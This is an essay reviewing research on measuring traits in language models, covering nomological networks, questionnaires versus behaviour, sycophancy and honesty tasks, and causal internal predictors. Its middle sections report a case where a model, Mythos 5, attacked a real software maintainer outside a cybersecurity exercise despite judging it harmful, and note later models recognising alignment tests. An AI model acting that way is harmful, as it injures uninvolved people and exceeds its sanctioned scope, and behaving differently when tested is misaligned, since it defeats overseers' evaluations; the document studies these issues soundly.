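Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers who study capabilities such as reasoning should prefer nomological networks to the causal theory. Showing that reasoning exists as an attribute inside a language model would take strong evidence, and studies of models' internals have mostly explained narrower things, such as how a network adds numbers. Refusing to speak of reasoning would be too strict, because the word helps people describe and predict what language models do. A defender of the causal theory could instead say that a capability is just the behaviour. Freiesleben replies that one behaviour generally doesn't cause another, so this leaves only a pattern of correlations, which a nomological network already describes.

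In Freiesleben's proposed method, researchers specify the network before writing any tests. For reasoning, the network could come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported account of human abilities that relates reasoning to narrow tasks, such as continuing a number series, and to other abilities, such as working memory. Researchers then build a benchmark for each task and combine the results into a reasoning score. They check across many language models whether this score rises with working memory and is unrelated to emotional intelligence. If not, they revise the benchmarks or the network.

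The argument is weaker for personality traits than for reasoning. A language model that solves a logic puzzle has done some reasoning, so the test samples that capability, whereas a model that agrees with "I sympathise with others' feelings" has only described itself. Showing that the trait exists is also less of an obstacle. Researchers have already steered traits such as altruism and measured the effect on behaviour, and although the results are mixed, experiments can test the causal claim. One behaviour can also sometimes cause another, since a chatbot's earlier answers can change its later ones in the same conversation.

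The human network for personality also fits language models badly. Zierahn and colleagues found that four of the Big Five traits merged into one, even though they had adapted the items to language models, so the wording does not easily explain the result. A researcher could revise the network so that conscientiousness and agreeableness always go together. But this would change what those words mean, and Freiesleben recommends starting from human networks partly to keep technical terms close to their everyday meaning.

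The case for nomological networks is stronger when researchers measure a trait through behaviour, for example by counting how often a chatbot corrects a user's mistakes. Such a count samples the behaviour itself, as a logic puzzle samples reasoning.

### Whether more tests can identify a trait

Realists object that a loose network can't determine which attribute a test measures, as in Borsboom's example of intelligence and years of schooling. Cronbach and Meehl conceded much of this. They called psychology's laws crude and incomplete, and wrote that psychologists could say what anxiety is only when they knew all the laws about it. Hathcoat reports a broad consensus that nobody has since found the kind of network they described in education or the social sciences. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, adds that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to use such networks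 to quantify construct validity.

Freiesleben answers that psychologists have thin networks because they can't easily give the same people many different tests, whereas a language model can take any number. More tests do help, because they make it much less likely that a different construct would match all the predicted relations by accident. If a theory specifies only whether a construct's relation to each of the other measures is positive, negative or absent, five relations allow 3⁵, or 243, patterns, and 40 allow about 12 quintillion.

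However, giving language models more tests does not reduce the chance error in each correlation, which depends on the number of models. With 56 models, unrelated tests typically correlate about 0.13 above or below zero by chance. If each model took 200 tests, there would be 19,900 correlations, and about 1,000 of them would be statistically significant at the 5% level even if no two tests were related. Models from the same family also resemble one another, which makes the effective sample smaller. Fine-tuned variants could supply more respondents, but conclusions about them might not apply to chatbots from different companies.

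Even perfect correlations could not distinguish between attributes that always occur together. Sühr and colleagues imagine a new benchmark of general intelligence that agrees with all the earlier ones. If those really measure how much computing power went into pre-training, the agreement suggests that the new one does too. The same problem arises if developers always train honesty and modesty together. Only an experiment that separates the two can then show which one a test measures.

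Cronbach and Meehl allowed for experiments, so a nomological network can include laws about what happens when someone changes a trait. But a network with many such laws contains most of the evidence that the causal theory requires. The remaining disagreement is about whether "honesty" then refers to something in the language model or just summarises the laws.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

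*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) draws on both traditions in a framework of dual validity. Psychometric evidence concerns what a score means, and causal evidence concerns whether a change in the prompt alone produced a change in the answers. Research on language models needs both kinds because the same answer often serves as a measurement and as the outcome of an experiment. For instance, if researchers compare cultures by prompting in Chinese and English, and one prompt is longer, they can't tell whether culture, language or length caused a difference in the answers.

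The evidence that Lin requires increases with the ambition of the claim, as these examples about anxiety illustrate.

| Claim | Main evidence required |
|---|---|
| A language model can detect anxiety in diaries | Accuracy, and stability when the prompt changes |
| A language model has an anxious profile | Evidence of what its scores mean, under controlled conditions |
| A language model answers as anxious people do | A match with human data that survives changes of format |
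| A language model helps to explain human anxiety | Evidence that its internal processes resemble human ones |

Even the first claim requires reliable answers, because unreliability limits how strongly test scores can correlate with other measures. A test with a reliability of 0.40 cannot be expected to correlate above √0.40, or about 0.63, with anything.

Lin accepts the causal theory's point that good statistics do not show what, if anything, a score refers to. Lin also argues that a language model produces anxious-sounding text by predicting the next token, not by evaluating threats as anxious people do. The conclusion may be true, but the reason is weak, because "predicting the next token" describes what developers trained the network to do and leaves open how the network does it. A network could represent how anxious a character is because this improves its predictions. The kind of intervention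 that causal abstraction describes could test whether it does.

Lin recommends looking for computational analogs, which keep a construct's role in a theory but allow a different mechanism. Sühr and colleagues go further in their position paper and call for tests designed specifically for AI. They compare giving a human personality test to a language model with attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead. The comparison assumes the point in dispute, that language models have nothing like personality, and Sühr and colleagues concede that nobody can prove it.

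Their complaint about undemanding studies is more persuasive. In one large human sample, average Big Five scores lay between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. A language model that always chooses the same option will average 3 on a balanced scale, so it will look human on most traits. A study that only compares averages will therefore almost certainly find a humanlike personality. Sühr and colleagues want researchers to make predictions that would probably be false if the trait were absent, as Meehl later urged psychologists to do.

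A new AI-specific construct has hardly any network, so its meaning will at first be even looser than that of a human trait. Cronbach and Meehl's history of the thermometer suggests how it could improve. People first judged heat by touch, and they took the mercury column seriously because it roughly agreed with those judgements. It then proved more regular than touch, and physicists eventually explained why it worked. A test of deference in chatbots could likewise start from users' rough judgements of which chatbots give in too easily. Contreras's deference scale still has to pass that first stage, since the rating items and the scenarios ranked the language models very differently.

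## Predicting behaviour in new situations from a trait score

A company that has measured a chatbot's honesty or restraint usually wants to know how it will behave in untested situations. Realists claim that their view better supports such predictions, because if a trait causes both the questionnaire answers and other behaviour, the answers are evidence about behaviour that nobody has observed. A correlation alone describes only the cases observed so far and may not hold once conditions change.

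### From a cause to a prediction

The realist's argument has three steps.

1. Differences in a trait cause differences in the answers, so the answers are evidence of the trait's level.
2. The same trait causes differences in behaviour, including behaviour in untested situations.
3. The answers therefore help to predict that behaviour.

Suppose that across many language models, scores on a restraint questionnaire correlate at 0.6 with restraint in coding tasks, which correlates at 0.6 with restraint in handling money. If nobody has measured the correlation between questionnaire scores and restraint with money, the two known correlations show only that it lies between −0.28 and 1. Models with high scores might therefore tend to be slightly more reckless with money.

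Now suppose that one trait affects the questionnaire, coding and money measures, with loadings q, c and m, and that nothing else connects them. The two known correlations, both 0.6, are then qc and cm, and the missing one is qm. The product of the known correlations is qm × c², which cannot exceed qm because c is at most 1. The missing correlation must therefore be at least 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, a minimum that the known correlations would not guarantee without the assumption of a common cause.

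In this example, however, someone has already watched language models handle money. When a situation is new for every model, the realist needs a further assumption. Behaviour in situation s can be written like an answer to an item:

behaviourₛ = αₛ + λₛ × trait + error.

The existence of the trait does not determine λₛ, its effect in the new situation. That effect could be large, small or zero.

### How each step can fail

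The context may override the trait. A language model's restraint might normally determine how often it asks before deleting files. But if the operator forbids questions, every model will ask about equally rarely, whatever its restraint. Similarly, the character description overrode steering in Frising and Balcells' experiment.

The situation may also not trigger the trait, much as a fragile glass stays whole until someone drops it. A possible example comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 was working on one of the institute's cybersecurity exercises when it tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise.

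In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in simulation. They added evidence that the maintainer was a real person to the model's summary of its earlier work, then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 additions. Six of the seven language models compared often attacked in conditions where they answered, when asked, that this would harm real people.

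Explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11–57% of the runs that included an attack, depending on the model. In many of the other runs, the models may not have applied the judgement they gave when asked, although written reasoning can leave things out. They may also have overridden that judgement. Mythos 5 often concluded on poor evidence that the maintainer was simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that a drive to complete the task biased its reasoning. On either explanation, a model's correct judgement about the situation did not predict how it acted in it.

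Finally, whatever causes a model's answers may not affect anything else it does. For example, the steering vectors changed how language models described their risk-taking but not the risks they took. A questionnaire could be a valid test of whatever those vectors changed and still be useless for predicting which risks a model will take.

A realist can check for these failures in advance, but only by knowing how the trait works and when it operates, which is much more than knowing that it exists.

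### Predicting from past behaviour

The main alternative to using a trait score is to observe what a language model does in similar situations and predict that it will behave the same way. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) defends this approach. People's Big Five scores predict mortality, divorce and success at work, but language models can recognise a test and adjust their answers, and their scores predict behaviour poorly. The paper therefore profiles patterns of behaviour directly, using human personality facets only to ensure that the test situations are varied enough.

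Suppose a chatbot corrected the user's mistake in 45 of 50 trial conversations about travel. The estimated rate is 90%, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. This rate is a good prediction for the next travel conversation whether or not the chatbot has a trait of honesty.

Prediction is harder when an angry user asks about the dose of a medicine. The record applies only if this conversation is similar enough to the recorded ones, and someone has to decide whether the topic or the anger matters. A realist would say that this is a question about causes. The company could also learn from other chatbots which changes of situation usually matter, without naming a trait. The two approaches differ less than they seem to, since the realist also needs evidence about λₛ and will usually get it by observing behaviour in related situations.

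Behaviour in tests can mislead too. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight language models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of the runs, and three later Anthropic models did so in 1% or fewer. The later models were also much more likely to recognise that the challenge was an alignment test, so the researchers cannot tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

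### Trait scores and behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested directly whether trait scores predict behaviour. They gave 12 post-trained language models two questionnaires, one on the Big Five and one on self-regulation. They then adapted four kinds of task from psychology:

- a card game in which turning over more cards brings more reward and more risk;
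- a word-association test for stereotypes;
- factual questions on which the model rates its confidence twice;
- moral dilemmas on which a user disagrees with the model's first answer.

Changing the answer to match the user's counts as sycophancy, and the confidence ratings yield two measures of honesty.

About 24% of the associations between a trait and a measure of behaviour were statistically significant, compared with the 5% expected by chance, so the test answers and the behaviour were at least weakly related. But only 52% of these significant associations had the direction that psychologists find in people, and chance would give 50%. The largest Qwen model did better, with 82% of all its associations in the human direction. The figures for GPT-4o (68%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64%) were not clearly above chance.

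These figures are weaker evidence against traits than they seem. The researchers analysed each language model separately, over 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and repetition. The model's weights were the same in all 27, so any trait that the weights determine had little opportunity to vary. A trait could also affect a language model's behaviour in a different direction from the one found in people.

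Their persona experiment avoids the first problem because it varied the self-descriptions strongly. The researchers told the models to be agreeable and checked which measurements predicted that instruction. Agreeableness scores predicted it very clearly (regression coefficient 3.95), whereas the coefficient for sycophancy was 0.03. The effect on sycophancy depended on the persona's wording, and at least one version had a clear but much smaller effect. A self-regulation persona similarly raised self-regulation scores without reliably changing behaviour in the card game.

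*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turns each questionnaire statement into scenarios about the same disposition. These scenarios are closer to the questionnaire than a card game, which may be too remote from a statement about being careful. Even so, across 25 language models and four traits, self-reports often failed to predict how the models ranked in the scenarios.

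Another objection is that human traits are the wrong ones to measure in language models. Contreras tested this with the five factors from the questionnaire about what language models do. Each of the 25 models answered 20 ordinary user prompts five times, giving 2,500 replies. Three language models rated all the replies, and 151 people rated 300 of them. Unlike the 2025 study, this one compares language models with each other, as a buyer would.

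| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and language model ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The self-reports had an average correlation of 0.09 with the human ratings. If both follow bell curves, the language model with the higher self-reported score in a pair would also get the higher human rating about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Guardedness is the clearest example, because people and language models agreed well about which models were guarded. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

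Verbosity did best, reaching 71% of the highest correlation that the reliability of the measures allowed. Even so, self-reported verbosity correlated only 0.12 with the number of words in the replies. With only 25 language models, the individual correlations are also imprecise, and the one for verbosity could plausibly be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.70.

Contreras also applied the lower limit from the restraint example. Self-reported responsiveness correlated 0.53 with ratings by language model judges, which correlated 0.59 with ratings by human judges. If a single trait accounted for all three measures, self-reports should correlate at least about 0.3 with the human ratings, but the observed correlation was 0.18. The shortfall could be due to chance. If it is real, self-reports and language model judges share something that human judges do not, and a company that checked a questionnaire only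 against language model judges would trust it too much.

### Intentions about a specific behaviour

Broad traits predict single acts poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. The psychologist Icek Ajzen's 1991 theory of planned behaviour holds that people's intentions predict their acts, and that those intentions depend on their attitude to the act, the social pressure they feel and the control they think they have. Its questions are narrower than those about broad traits because they specify the act and its setting. For instance, they ask whether someone intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular game, rather than whether that person is cautious in general. In people, intentions measured this way correlate about 0.47 with behaviour.

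In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (June 2026), Kocielnik, Han and colleagues tested this approach on 11 language models, using the same four kinds of task as in 2025. Each model completed questionnaires and tasks under 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt. Each behaviour-specific questionnaire came in two versions that described opposite policies, such as playing the card game to avoid losses or to seek gains. This gave about 54 observations per model and task. The questionnaire and the task shared a conversation in some runs and had separate conversations in others. No prompt asked the model to act consistently.

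When the questions and tasks were in the same conversation, the narrower questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on the card game, sycophancy and honesty tasks, close to the human level. On the same tasks, the best Big Five trait had a correlation of only 0.06 or 0.07. Across all four tasks, three of the 88 Big Five correlations were statistically significant, compared with about four expected by chance, and only one of the three was in the expected direction.

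The next table gives the average correlation between answers and behaviour in each arrangement. The second-to-last column shows how closely the answers matched between the two arrangements, and the last column shows the same for behaviour. The honesty figures are based on the attitude questions, and the others are based on the intention questions.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Match of answers | Match of behaviour |
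|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

When the questionnaire was no longer in the context, the link disappeared for sycophancy but mostly remained for honesty. Implicit bias had a strong link in the opposite direction, where stronger intentions to avoid bias went with more stereotyped associations. The researchers had expected this direction, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it.

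The averages also hide large differences between language models. Over all four tasks, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive link in separate conversations. The link went from 0.75 to 0.65 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 0.38 to 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B, but fell from 0.72 to −0.14 for Qwen3-235B.

### Common cause or priming

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues explain the contrast between honesty and sycophancy by distinguishing a common cause from priming. With a common cause, a stable state of the language model shapes both its questionnaire answers and its behaviour, so the two should stay linked even in separate conversations. With priming, answering the questionnaire changes the behaviour. A language model that has just considered deferring to others may then do so, but the effect disappears in a new conversation. In the network account, priming is an edge from an earlier part of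 the conversation to a later one.

The sycophancy results fit priming well. The models answered the questions fairly consistently in both arrangements, but their behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other. If a safety audit put the questions and the test in one conversation, stated intentions would predict sycophancy there, but not in conversations where nobody had asked the questions first.

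The case for a common cause is less secure. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues attribute the surviving correlations between answers and behaviour to the lasting effects of training. But they again calculated each correlation within a single model, whose weights never varied, and whatever connects answers with behaviour must vary between observations. The obvious candidates are the system prompt, the temperature, the seed and the version of the questionnaire. A system prompt could be a common cause of both answers and behaviour, but it would be part of the situation, not a lasting trait.

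The scoring may also have created part of the pattern. The researchers set the sign of the behaviour score according to the policy the questionnaire described. Suppose a language model has the same bias score, 0.5, in every conversation and always endorses unbiased sorting more strongly than sorting by intuition. Its behaviour would be scored as −0.5 when its stated intention was high and +0.5 when its stated intention was low. The correlation would be strongly negative in both arrangements, and the behaviour would seem to match perfectly, even though the model's bias never changed.

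This would fit the figures for implicit bias. It might also explain why Qwen3-235B's sycophancy scores in the two arrangements had a correlation of −0.96, since a new conversation contains no trace of the policy in the questionnaire. The link for implicit bias also appeared in a check based on the difference between the two policies, but that check would not remove the problem if it used the same adjusted scores. For honesty, the researchers could not run a clean version of the check, and they call the evidence for a common cause provisional.

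They also tried 30 character descriptions instead of varying the sampling settings and system prompts. In separate conversations, the descriptions made the answers more stable in 75% of the combinations of model and task. The descriptions did not restore the link with behaviour for any of the nine language models that lacked it, and on honesty the correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.38. A company that gives its chatbot a cautious persona may therefore find that the chatbot consistently describes itself as cautious but does not behave more cautiously.

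Questionnaires may still help in choosing between language models. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues report that differences in self-reports between models were associated with differences in behaviour. Contreras found almost no such association, using other questions and ordinary prompts instead of psychological tasks. A buyer would therefore need to check whether questionnaire scores predict the particular behaviour they care about.

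### Causes inside the network as predictors

The best support for the realist's argument comes from research on whether models answer correctly. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked whether the features a network uses to solve a task predict its performance under changed conditions better than features that merely correlate with success. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, one of which was to decide whether an item's price lay between two limits.

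The researchers first used distributed alignment search to find the activations that carried the relevant variable in familiar examples, such as whether the price is above the lower limit. For a new question, they copied those activations into several questions that the network had already answered correctly. If the outputs changed as they should under the correct method, the network had probably computed the variable properly for the new question, so the researchers predicted that it would answer correctly.

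They compared this method with the network's confidence in its answer and with a classifier trained on the activations at the end of the prompt. The scores below are the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the changed version of the price task, a lira sign replaced the dollar sign.

| Basis of the prediction | Familiar questions | Changed currency sign |
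|---|---|---|
| The network's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Activations at the end of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Causal variables | 0.907 | 0.856 |

On familiar questions, the classifier did slightly better than the causal method. With the new currency sign, the classifier was little better than guessing, while the causal method lost only a little accuracy. Many features correlate with success under familiar conditions, but most of them do not help cause it. The causal method was best in eight of ten such changes across the five tasks, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods.

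The causal method had no clear advantage on familiar questions in a broad multiple-choice exam, where the researchers knew little about how the network finds its answers. A variable that affects the output also does not necessarily predict whether the answer will be correct. Some variables in early layers had strong effects on the output but predicted success poorly, probably because the network computes them whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

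Correctness is also much easier to predict than character. A researcher can specify the variable in advance for a question about prices, because it has a right answer and a known method for reaching it, but nobody has a comparable method for being kind to a bereaved customer. The conditions were also changed only in ways that should make no difference, such as a new currency sign or a spelling mistake. A new situation often changes what honesty or kindness requires, and it is hard to predict how the language model will handle that change.

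Huang and colleagues' method reads the network's activations while it processes the new question, rather than predicting from an earlier score. A personality questionnaire is used to predict behaviour before anyone knows what the question will be. The closest equivalent of their method for character would be a monitor that checks in each conversation whether something like honesty is affecting the reply. It might have detected that a judgement about harm was playing no part in an attack, which a questionnaire given the week before could not do.
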